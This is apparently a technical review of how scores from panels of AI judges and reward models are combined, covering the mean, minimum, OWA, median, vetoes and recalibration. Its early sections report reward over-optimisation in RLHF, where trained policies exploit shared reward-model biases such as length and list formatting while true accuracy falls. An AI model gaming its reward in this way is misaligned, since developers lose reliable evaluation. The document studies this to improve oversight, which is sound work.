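| Rule | Summaries, separate pretraining | Summaries, shared pretraining | Replies, separate pretraining | Replies, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
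| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Every panel did better than a single reward model, which achieved 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. The mean was best in all four columns, and the minimum was last or within 0.1 points of last. Hahami and colleagues attribute the minimum's poor results to its discarding all the other models' scores. More cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for summaries graded by smaller reward models.

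These results are less favourable to the minimum than those Coste and colleagues found. One possible reason is that they searched through up to 12,500 answers, which gives rare overestimates far more chances to be selected. They also added random errors to the labels, whereas human preferences contain systematic tendencies that every model can learn.

Several of these tendencies appeared during reinforcement learning. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All five reward models favoured these changes. These runs used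 the mean of the five scores, but the minimum would also have been inflated because all five scores were.

Weakening the KL penalty made the damage worse. On the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, cutting the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's rating of the answers from 1.43 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 when it used the mean of five separately pretrained models.

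Later experiments confirm that panels delay or reduce over-optimisation without preventing it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the minimum and the variance penalty with four reward models, and over-optimisation still occurred with both. They attribute this to answers unlike those in the reward models' training data, which become more common as training goes on. A reward model's preferences matched those of the large model that stood in for human judgement in 75.91% of comparisons involving familiar kinds of answers, but in only 58.10% of those involving unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50%. Dai and colleagues got better results by penalising unfamiliar words directly, whatever score the answer received.

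In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated solutions to school maths problems, and their combined judgement served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as the number of averaged reward models grows, training approaches the result of using their long-run average as the reward. Independent errors disappear from that average, but any shared bias remains, so adding more models of the same kind doesn't remove it.

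### Other ways to use disagreement

Taking the minimum penalises answers on which graders disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) instead ignored answers during training if two model judges disagreed by more than 30% of the rating scale. They trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a test of health advice. The model scored 0.296 when trained with one judge, 0.338 with the other, and 0.307 with the mean of both. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the most disagreement raised the last score to 0.347. The gain over the better judge is small, and the experiment didn't include the minimum. Still, if the harsher judge is wrong, ignoring an answer does less harm than penalising it.

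The lowest-score idea can also be used without separate reward models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several versions of the answering model on separate parts of the preference data. They then make each answer's probability proportional to the lowest probability any version gives it, after a correction for each version. Suppose one version gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Without the correction, the minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 20%, 60% and 20%. The second answer becomes the most likely because both versions give it a reasonably high probability, although neither ranks it first.

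The method improved on standard preference training for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Because each version is trained on different data, one mislabelled comparison can distort only one of them, though a general preference for long answers among the annotators would still affect them all.

### What optimisation adds to scoring

The highest score found in a search tends to be further off than the score of a fixed output, and its error grows with the number of candidates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a limit on this error for panels that use the mean. If the panel's error has variance v and the search covers K candidates, the winner's score is on average too high by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve.

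The next table applies this formula to judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Candidates | One judge | Five judges, independent errors | Five judges, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The limit is higher with five correlated judges and 1,000 candidates than with one judge and 10 candidates. Even with unlimited judges at that correlation, the limit for 1,000 candidates would only fall from 0.27 to 0.24. The formula also covers other averages that give each judge a fixed weight, but not the minimum, which puts all the weight on whichever judge gives the lowest score.

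Reinforcement learning can amplify a scoring error far more. In the ideal solution that Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(r/c), where r is the reward and c is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales all the probabilities. Overrating an answer by 0.5 therefore makes it 1.6 times as likely, relative to correctly scored answers, when c is 1, and 148 times as likely when c is 0.1.

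Even when the judges agree, a search may have found answers that they all misjudge. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish an answer that every judge overrates by 0.2 from one that is really 0.2 better. Developers need an outside check, such as human labels or tests that run the code, and they need to apply it to answers produced late in the optimisation too, because catch rates measured on ordinary answers may not hold for those.

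## Panels in which the lone critic is wrong

Optimisation mostly exploits scores that are too high, but when a panel grades finished outputs, false low scores can do as much harm. A large weight on the lowest score magnifies them. Suppose an output deserves 0.80 and four of five graders give it that score, but the fifth returns 0 because its software failed. The median is still 0.80, but the mean falls to 0.64, and an OWA that puts 0.60 of its weight on the lowest score falls to 0.32. If the fifth grader had returned a false 1 instead, that OWA would have risen only to 0.81. Pessimistic weights limit the effect of a score that is too high, but they give most of the influence to the lowest score, whether or not it is justified.

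### A model of faulty graders

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, assume that each grader usually works properly and sometimes fails. A working grader's scores are right on average, while a failing grader can return anything. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model. If grader i fails on a share αᵢ of outputs and then gives mᵢ on average, the panel's mean is off by an average of

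[α₁(m₁ − y) + … + αₙ(mₙ − y)] / n

where y is the true score. Acharya and colleagues prove that this error has no upper limit, however large the panel, because a failing grader's scores can be as far from y as we like. The result is less alarming on a fixed scale. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and every grader fails on 10% of outputs, the mean can't be off by more than 0.1 on average.

A grader's zero can be a formatting error. The researchers tested 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters, and their software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a judge's answer. This happened on 0.59% of answers in one dataset and 3.38% in another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33%. If five graders each independently produced false zeros on 3.38% of outputs, about 16% of outputs would get at least one, and a panel with a one-vote veto would fail them all. Treating an unreadable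 answer as missing, as Microsoft's Vally does, avoids most of this harm.

### Breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of graders whose faulty scores can push the result arbitrarily far. The mean of five graders' scores has a breakdown point of 1/5, since one faulty score is enough. The median's is 3/5, because two faulty graders can't move the middle score outside the range of the other three graders' scores.

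An OWA that gives any weight to the highest or lowest score has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean. This includes every OWA with maximum-entropy weights, even the minimum and maximum. To withstand one faulty grader that could err in either direction, an OWA must give no weight to the highest or lowest score. On a fixed scale, no score can be arbitrarily far off, so the weight on the lowest score is a more useful guide than the breakdown point to the damage a false zero can do.

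### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, which extends the median to graders that score several qualities. Each grader's scores form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each grader's point by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. With one score per grader and an odd number of graders, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

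Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 for both accuracy and clarity on a scale from 0 to 5. Two working graders give (3, 3) and (2, 2), and a faulty one gives (0, 5).

| Rule | Result | Distance from the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Median of each quality separately | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

The separate medians miss part of the problem because they never look at the two scores together.

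### What the corruption tests found

The researchers tested panels of three judges, using ratings from people or from GPT-4 as the reference. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual scores with faulty ones and measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the reference that gives large errors extra weight.

When 30% of the scores were each set at random to the top or bottom of the scale, a panel of small judges had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% lower than the error of about 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9%, and at most 6.4%, higher than the mean's.

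The largest gains came from faulty scores far outside the 0-to-4 scale. At a corruption rate of 40%, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2. Both errors were larger than the scale itself, so neither result was usable. Checking that scores were within range would have removed most of the problem.

Of these tests, false zeros most resemble a lone critic who is wrong, and the two rules handled them about equally well, with differences within 0.3 in either direction. Acharya and colleagues call those differences negligible, although the 19% gain above is also a difference of only 0.27.

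A simple calculation suggests why the median has no clear advantage here. Suppose each of three graders scores outputs perfectly except when it fails and returns zero, and the failures are independent. At a failure rate of 30%, two or more graders fail together on 22% of outputs, which makes the median zero. The mean is wrong more often, but by less. The median has a lower root-mean-square error than the mean only if the failure rate is below one in six.

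The larger difficulty is the assumption that working graders are right on average, which makes a lone low score look like a fault almost by definition. In Jain and colleagues' study of 14 judges, most missed more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback, so a critic who disagreed with the majority was often right. The median would have ignored that critic too. Acharya and colleagues measured distance from reference ratings, which doesn't show how many bad outputs a rule lets through.

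### DLawBench's median

*DLawBench* uses the median so that if one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the other two determine the score. Across 168,383 sets of three scores, the median and the mean differed by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on the quality being scored. When judges scored whether a legal memo resolved the issues that experts had listed, the two differed by more than 0.05 in 51.3% of cases.

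Ten legal experts also checked the panel's verdicts on 422 items. The panel matched the experts' majority on 95.5% of them, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 89.4%. This is good evidence for the panel, but it can't show that the median is better than the mean, because the experts didn't assess the two rules separately.

The rule also changes when a model comes from a judge's own company. That judge doesn't score it, and the benchmark averages the two remaining scores. If those are 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, whereas in a full panel a second 1 would have made the result 1. This affects eight of the 26 models, including the top five, so one strict judge can lower their scores in a way it can't lower the others'.

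### When the lone critic is usually the same judge

One judge may cast most of the fail votes that no other judge shares. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) had three models check whether answers about office documents contained the facts listed by experts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the items, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%.

We can work out how often each judge was the lone dissenter using these figures and the rate at which each pair of judges agreed. Gemini alone failed about 12% of the items, GPT alone about 1%, and Claude alone almost none, so roughly nine in ten lone fails came from Gemini. If a single fail vote were enough to reject an item, the panel would have passed about 41% of the items, almost the same as Gemini by itself, and the other two judges would have added very little. Shaik and colleagues use a majority vote, which passes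 about 54%.

Gemini's strictness doesn't prove that it was wrong, since the other two judges may have been too lenient. But a fail from a judge that fails more than half of all items is weaker evidence that an item is bad than one from a judge that fails few, unless the strict judge also catches many more bad items.

### Panels with an appointed critic

Some designers tell one grader to be critical. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026; a different paper from Jain and colleagues', which has the same main title) paired a strict judge with a lenient one. Six models took both roles on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries. The strict judge was prompted to assume that the text had flaws. Both judges gave scores from 1 to 5, then revised them over four rounds in which they read each other's scores and reasons. The final score was the plain mean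 of their two scores.

| Average score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Neutral judge alone | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Midpoint of strict and lenient | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Strict and lenient after discussion | 2.90 | 3.83 |

The final scores were well below the midpoint. They were equivalent to giving the strict judge a weight of about 80% on essays and 71% on summaries, although the formula gave it 50%. A panel whose stated rule is the mean can therefore still be pessimistic if the graders confer before settling on their scores.

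The discussion also moved scores away from the human ratings. The root-mean-square error on essays was 0.644 for a neutral judge and 0.935 for the strict and lenient pair. When two neutral judges held the same kind of discussion, the error was 0.733, so most of the increase came from the roles. The pair's error was more than twice the neutral judge's for GPT-4o-mini on essays, but about the same for Gemma 3 27B. None of the six models was a leading one by late 2026, and stronger models might be less swayed by the strict judge.

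Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel that limits its critic's power. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and decided whether a claim followed from the evidence supplied. The skeptic has what Ji calls a veto, but a majority verdict takes precedence, so the skeptic can't block a claim that the advocate and the expert both accept. The veto only matters when no verdict has two votes, for example because one grader abstains.

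The panel mostly erred by rejecting claims that the evidence supported. Ji tried the original prompts and seven alternatives on 120 claims. The panel got 49 wrong every time, and in 40 of those it rejected a supported claim. Requiring a majority doesn't help when the graders share a mistake, and these graders often did. The advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86.

The skeptic's errors were more independent. On one dataset, their correlation with the advocate's errors was only 0.29, compared with 0.93 between the advocate's and the expert's. The advocate and the expert could outvote the skeptic even though they added little to each other's judgement. The skeptic's objections may therefore have deserved more weight than the rule gave them, but Ji doesn't report how often the skeptic was right when it was the only grader to fail an output.

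### How much a lone fail is worth

Suppose that 10% of outputs are bad and that five independent graders each fail 30% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. A bad output gets exactly one fail with probability 5 × 0.30 × 0.70⁴ = 0.360, and a good output does with probability 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.092. Among 1,000 outputs, about 36 bad ones and 83 good ones get exactly one fail, so an output with a single fail has a 36/119, or 30%, chance of being bad.

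If the false-fail rate is 10% instead, 295 good outputs get exactly one fail, and the chance that an output with exactly one fail is bad falls to 36/331, or 11%. The next table gives this chance for other numbers of fails.

| Fails out of five | False-fail rate 2% | False-fail rate 5% | False-fail rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 90% | 62% | 32% |
| 3 | 99% | 93% | 64% |

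At a false-fail rate of 10%, a lone fail barely changes the probability that an output is bad, which was 10% before grading. The fail multiplies the odds that the output is bad by three, but each of the four passes multiplies them by 0.78, and together the passes nearly cancel the fail. If the false-fail rate is between about 12% and the catch rate of 30%, an output with one fail is less likely to be bad than an ungraded one.

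A lone fail here is right more often than wrong only if the false-fail rate is below about 0.8%. A veto can still make sense at higher rates if passing a bad output does more harm than failing a good one. If it does five times as much harm, the panel should fail any output with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad. A lone fail then justifies rejection at a false-fail rate of 2%, but not at 5% or 10%.

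Shared errors change these figures. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.4, and we use the same beta model as for the 14 judges with a false-fail rate of 2%, the chance that an output with a lone fail is bad rises from 30% to 44%. This is because the four passes partly repeat one another, so they count for less against the fail. With two fails, the chance drops from 90% to 55%, because the fails also partly repeat each other.

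### Remedies and their costs

Putting the graders on one scale before combining their scores corrects for a critic that is merely strict. Suppose the fifth grader in the five-grader example, which gave 0.20, averages 0.25 across all outputs while the others average 0.80. Adding 0.55 to its scores turns the 0.20 into 0.75, and the OWA rises from 0.455 to 0.785. This correction would probably have helped with the strict judge in Song and colleagues' experiment. Working alone, that judge ranked the essays almost as well as the neutral judge (rank correlations with human ratings were 0.499 and 0.504), so its main fault was scoring too low.

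The correction works only if all the graders scored the same outputs, or at least comparable ones. If a grader scores low on average because it notices faults that the others miss, raising its scores hides those faults. The correction also can't fix pass/fail verdicts, because a fail doesn't show how close the output came to passing.

A panel could instead require two fails to reject an output, a milder version of the four-vote veto on the panel of 14. The table shows the results this rule would give for 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, with the independent graders above. The last row assumes that a person checks every output with exactly one fail and always judges it correctly.

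| Rule | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected, false-fail rate 2% | Good outputs rejected, false-fail rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fail is enough | 83 | 86 | 369 |
| Two fails needed | 47 | 3 | 73 |
| Two fails, or one fail that a person confirms | 83 | 3 | 73 |

Requiring two fails to reject an output saves many good outputs, but it lets through 36 bad ones that only one grader caught. Having a person review every output with a single fail catches those 36. If the false-fail rate is 2%, the person checks 119 outputs, of which about one in three is bad. At 10%, they check 331, of which about one in nine is bad, and that many false alarms may lead them to approve outputs without much thought.

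A panel can also give its graders different weights, so that an objection counts for more when it comes from a grader that is usually right. Broomell and Wagner's joint weighted average does this by combining grader weights with order weights. In the five-grader example, suppose the fifth grader often fails good outputs and gets a weight of 0.05, while the others get 0.2375 each. The fifth grader's share of the final score drops from 0.60 to 0.24, and the answer passes with 0.68. If the fifth grader is instead the most reliable and gets a weight of 0.40, with 0.15 for each of the others, its share rises to 0.80 and the answer fails with 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, and with equal weights for the other four, a grader can fail the answer alone only if its weight is more than one seventh.

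The joint weighted average handles a distrusted critic better than an ordinary OWA, but raising one grader's score can lower the combined score if it changes the order of the scores. Suppose three graders give 0.90, a trusted fourth gives 0.25 and the distrusted fifth gives 0.20. The combined score is 0.485. If the fifth grader raises its score to 0.30, the trusted grader's 0.25 becomes the lowest score and gets the large last weight, so the combined score falls to 0.407. Broomell and Wagner prove that this can't happen as long as the order of the scores stays the same.

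The grader weights have to come from labelled outputs, and a single weight per grader can't show both how often it passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones. A grader that misses most bad outputs but never fails a good one would get a low weight for accuracy on a set with many bad outputs, even though its rare fails are always correct and so should have the most influence on the verdict.

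## How pessimistic weights distort probabilities

When the order weights favour the lowest score, a panel's combined score is on average lower than the probability that the output is good, even if every grader is calibrated on its own. People tend to read the combined score as that probability, taking a score of 0.38 to mean a 38% chance that the output is good.

### Why the combined score is too low on average

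Suppose the order weights never decrease from the highest score to the lowest, so that w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ. Some algebra shows that

mean − OWA = (1/n) × the sum of (wⱼ − wᵢ)(bᵢ − bⱼ) over all pairs of positions i < j

In every pair, position i has a score at least as high as the other position's and a weight no higher, so neither bracket can be negative. The OWA therefore never exceeds the mean. If the last weight is larger than the first, the OWA equals the mean only when all the graders give the same score.

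For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.60 and an OWA of 0.37. Each pair of scores contributes the gap between the scores times the gap between their weights, which gives 0.02, 0.42 and 0.25. A third of their sum is 0.23, the difference between the mean and the OWA.

Low orness alone doesn't guarantee that the weighted average stays at or below the mean. Weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 have an orness of 0.4, but on scores of 1, 0 and 0 they give 0.40, while the mean is 0.33. The exact condition is that, for every k, the first k of the n weights add up to no more than k/n. The minimum meets this condition. The four-vote veto on 14 judges doesn't, since with 11 passes and 3 fails it gives 1, while the mean is 0.79.

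Suppose each grader's average score over all outputs equals the true share of good outputs. Calibrated graders always meet this condition, because among the outputs they give any particular score, the share that are good equals that score. The panel's mean score then also averages to the true share, whether or not the graders make the same mistakes. The OWA is never above the mean and is below it whenever the graders disagree, so its average is below the true share and it is not calibrated.

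Real judges often fail to meet the condition. Lenient judges, like most of those Jain and colleagues tested, pass more outputs than are good. A judge's stated confidence can also be far from its accuracy. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports tests of 14 models on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. Such overconfidence doesn't necessarily violate the condition, because a judge that gives both 0.95 and 0.05 too often can still be right on average.

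If judges score too high, pessimistic weights may happen to bring the average score across outputs down to the right level. The scores of individual outputs would still be wrong, because the weights lower a score only when the judges disagree.

### The shortfall grows with disagreement

With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give an OWA of 0.54, and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.42. Both sets have a mean of 0.60, so the OWA is 0.06 below the mean for the first set and 0.18 below it for the second. Tripling the distances between the scores triples this shortfall. When scores are evenly spaced, the shortfall is the range of the scores multiplied by (0.5 − orness).

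A pessimistic score depends on both how good an output is and how much the graders disagree about it. Suppose one model's answers all get 0.6 from every grader, and another's all get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The second model scores much lower under pessimistic weights, although the two have the same average grade. A subject in which quality is hard to judge would also score lower, for the same reason.

### Three calibrated graders

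Suppose half of all outputs are good and three graders each judge 80% of outputs correctly, with independent errors. Each grader gives 0.8 to outputs it judges good and 0.2 to the others, so its scores are calibrated.

The odds that the output is good start at 1 to 1. A favourable score multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and an unfavourable score divides them by 4. Two favourable scores and one unfavourable score give odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and three favourable scores give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. The OWA in the table has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

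| Favourable graders | Share of outputs | True chance of being good | Mean | OWA | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 26% | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The OWA averages 0.41, although half the outputs are good. Its largest error occurs when one grader objects and two approve, which is the case pessimistic weights are meant for. Such an output has an 80% chance of being good, but its combined score is 0.38. Although the OWA is too low on average, it is too high when at most one grader approves.

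The minimum's bias grows with the size of the panel, because an extra grader can lower the lowest score but never raise it. With graders like these, the minimum averages 0.50 for one grader, 0.36 for three, 0.30 for five and 0.23 for ten. It approaches 0.20 as the panel grows, while the true share stays at 0.50.

The mean has the right average, but it is also miscalibrated. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping outputs by score, finding the gap between the score and the true share of good outputs in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight. In this example the error is 0.19 for the mean, 0.21 for the OWA and 0.14 for the minimum. The lower error doesn't make the minimum the best rule, because a grader that gave every output 0.5 would have no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't distinguish good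 outputs from bad ones.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the share of labelled outputs with that score that are good. In the example, 0.80 becomes 0.985, 0.38 becomes 0.80, 0.26 becomes 0.20 and 0.20 becomes 0.015. This fully corrects the OWA's probabilities, because the OWA gives a different raw score for each number of favourable graders.

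The minimum gives 0.20 whether two, one or none of the graders are favourable. About 33% of the outputs with that score are good, so the best possible relabelling replaces 0.20 with 0.33. But some outputs in the group have an 80% chance of being good and others have a 1.5% chance, and the minimum doesn't distinguish between them.

The average squared error measures this loss. It is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a good output, 0 for a bad one), averaged over all outputs.

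| Rule | Raw scores | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.085 |
| Median | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| OWA | 0.146 | 0.085 |
| Minimum | 0.189 | 0.167 |
| One grader alone | 0.160 | 0.160 |

After recalibration, the OWA does exactly as well as the mean. The minimum of three graders' scores does slightly worse than a single grader, even with perfect relabelling.

An OWA also loses information when graders use more than two scores. Suppose three independent, calibrated graders each give one output 0.40, and give another 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20. If half of all outputs are good, multiplying the odds gives the first a 23% chance of being good and the second an 80% chance. The OWA gives them 0.40 and 0.38, which reverses their order. Most recalibration methods preserve order, so they can't correct this. The mean orders the two outputs correctly, at 0.40 and 0.60.

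### Why the mean isn't calibrated either

The mean's miscalibration in the example is an instance of a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. Such an average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle. The theorem concerns weights that belong to particular forecasters, so it doesn't cover OWAs in general.

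A short argument shows why. Let Y be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let P be the weighted average of the graders' scores. If each grader is calibrated, then

average of (Y × P) − average of P² = average variance of the scores within a panel

The variance here uses the graders' weights. If P were calibrated, the left side would be zero, so the graders would have to agree on every output. When they sometimes disagree, the left side is positive, so good outputs are more concentrated at high values of P than P implies. The mean is therefore underconfident overall. For example, three independent scores of 0.8 are stronger evidence than one, but their average is still 0.8.

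Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, the beta-transformed linear pool, averages the forecasts and then passes the result through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters control how strongly the curve pushes the average away from the middle. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. In the three-grader example, setting both to 6 is close to the best fit. An average of 0.60 then becomes 0.75, where the true chance is 0.80, and an average of 0.80 becomes 0.99, where the true chance is 0.985.

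*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that maximum likelihood can estimate the parameters and the forecasters' weights together, and the forecasts don't have to be calibrated first. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), the same transform can adjust a single forecast. A designer could therefore apply it to an OWA's result, using unequal parameters to correct a bias in one direction.

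Averaging remains popular despite these flaws. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an earlier judgement by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do as well as more complex methods or better. Methods with more parameters can lose their theoretical advantage if those parameters are estimated poorly.

### Vote shares from people and models

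People often treat a vote share, which is the mean of pass/fail verdicts, as a measure of confidence. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested this on 39 sets of human labels, including images, sentiment and toxic comments. Vote shares were mostly underconfident, with an average calibration error of 12.0 percentage points. Methods that estimate each person's reliability, such as the Dawid–Skene model (average error 13.6 points), were overconfident.

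The researchers tried to correct both with temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no question, this method raises p and 1 − p to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and chooses T to fit labelled data. It reduced the Dawid–Skene error to 5.9 points but the vote shares' error only to 10.6. Averaging the vote shares with the Dawid–Skene probabilities before scaling reduced the vote shares' error further, to 8.5. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten labels per item, the same procedure reduced the vote shares' error from 12.3 points to 1.9.

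Singer and colleagues also prove that in a very large panel of independent graders, vote shares are calibrated only if the graders are almost always right. Suppose 1,000 graders are each right 70% of the time. A good output gets about 700 passes and a bad one about 300, so the count distinguishes them almost with certainty. But the good output's vote share is only 0.7, even though it is almost certainly good. A pessimistic OWA would lower its score further, to about 0.34 under the cubic quantifier, Q(r) = r³.

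Panels of language models don't always fit this pattern. Singer and colleagues had 11 models, ten of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters, decide for 800 pairs of texts whether one followed from the other. The models' vote shares had a calibration error of about 2 points, compared with 16.9 points for the vote shares of human annotators on the same pairs. Temperature scaling raised the models' error to about 12 points. In another of their results for language models, it lowered the error from 9.2 points to 5.9.

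Shared mistakes could explain why the models' vote shares were so well calibrated. When graders err independently, the vote share is underconfident, because each extra vote adds evidence. If all the graders were copies of one model, they would always vote unanimously and the share would be overconfident. The two errors cancel somewhere between these extremes. Kohli's panel was overconfident when it voted unanimously.

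Unanimous votes may also be why temperature scaling fails. The method can't change a share of exactly 0 or 1, so a unanimous mistake gets an infinite penalty unless the software replaces the zero with a small number. A few such mistakes could push T so high that the other shares end up too close to 0.5.

### Multiplying the odds can overshoot

The three-grader example calculates the true chances by multiplying the odds, which is correct only if the graders err independently. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, used nearly the same method to combine nine small language models' answers to 1,560 questions. They estimated each model's reliability from how the models agreed with one another, without labels. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, more often than the best single model's, but the method gave them an average probability of 99.1%.

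The models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would. The method also counted each model's eight samples as separate pieces of evidence, which probably added to the overconfidence. Rozza and colleagues conclude that the probabilities need recalibration before anyone uses them as confidence scores.

Suppose the three graders in the example are still right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Under the beta model from the 14-judge panel, an output approved by three, two, one or none of the graders then has a 0.90, 0.63, 0.37 or 0.10 chance of being good, compared with 0.985, 0.80, 0.20 or 0.015 when their errors are independent. The mean's calibration error falls from 0.19 to 0.08. The OWA's average score rises from 0.41 to 0.45 because the graders disagree less often, but an output with one objection still scores 0.38, below its 0.63 chance of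 being good.

### Choosing a recalibration method

Temperature scaling is a poor choice for a pessimistic OWA because it never moves a score across 0.5. For example, no value of T can turn 0.38 into 0.80.

Platt scaling also allows a shift. It converts the score to log-odds, multiplies by one number, adds another and converts back. In the example, it can match both middle scores exactly, turning 0.38 into 0.80 and 0.26 into 0.20. But the same multiplier and shift turn the top score of 0.80 into 0.99998, when the true chance is 0.985. Beta calibration has three parameters and can bend the curve differently at its two ends.

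If the combined score takes only a few values, a table of observed frequencies avoids these problems. With many values, the designer needs to either fit a curve or use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as the score rises. Isotonic regression is flexible enough to overfit a small labelled set.

### How many labels recalibration needs

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) studied recalibration on panels of 38 to 174 judges, each choosing the better of two answers. Li concluded that keeping every judge and recalibrating usually works better than keeping only the most accurate ones. With beta calibration, the error dropped sharply at around 30 labels on most of the four benchmarks. On RewardBench, a panel of the five best judges needed more than 300 labels to match the error that the full panel reached with 75.

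These numbers are probably unreliable. On JudgeBench, recalibrating the vote share raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 100%. Recalibrating a single score doesn't normally do this, because it adds no information about which pairs the majority got wrong. Most likely, nearly all the correct answers were coded the same way, so the calibrator could be right every time by always giving that answer. Temperature scaling can't learn this shortcut. With 150 labels on JudgeBench, it reduced the full panel's error from about 1.22 to 0.55, whereas beta calibration reduced it to 0.016.

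Li's mathematical argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these results. An ideal calibrator that receives every verdict can't do worse when more judges are added. On a yes-or-no question, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the calibrator can reverse its verdicts. But the calibrator needs to be given which judge gave which verdict. Once a rule has reduced the verdicts to one number, recalibrating that number can't recover the judges' individual reliability.

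Estimating a true share of 0.80 to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 62 labelled outputs with a given score. In the three-grader example, 24% of outputs have exactly one objection, so the designer would need to label about 260 randomly chosen outputs to find 62 of them. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the total to about 1,000. The designer would need fewer labels if they sampled at random only from the outputs with one objection.

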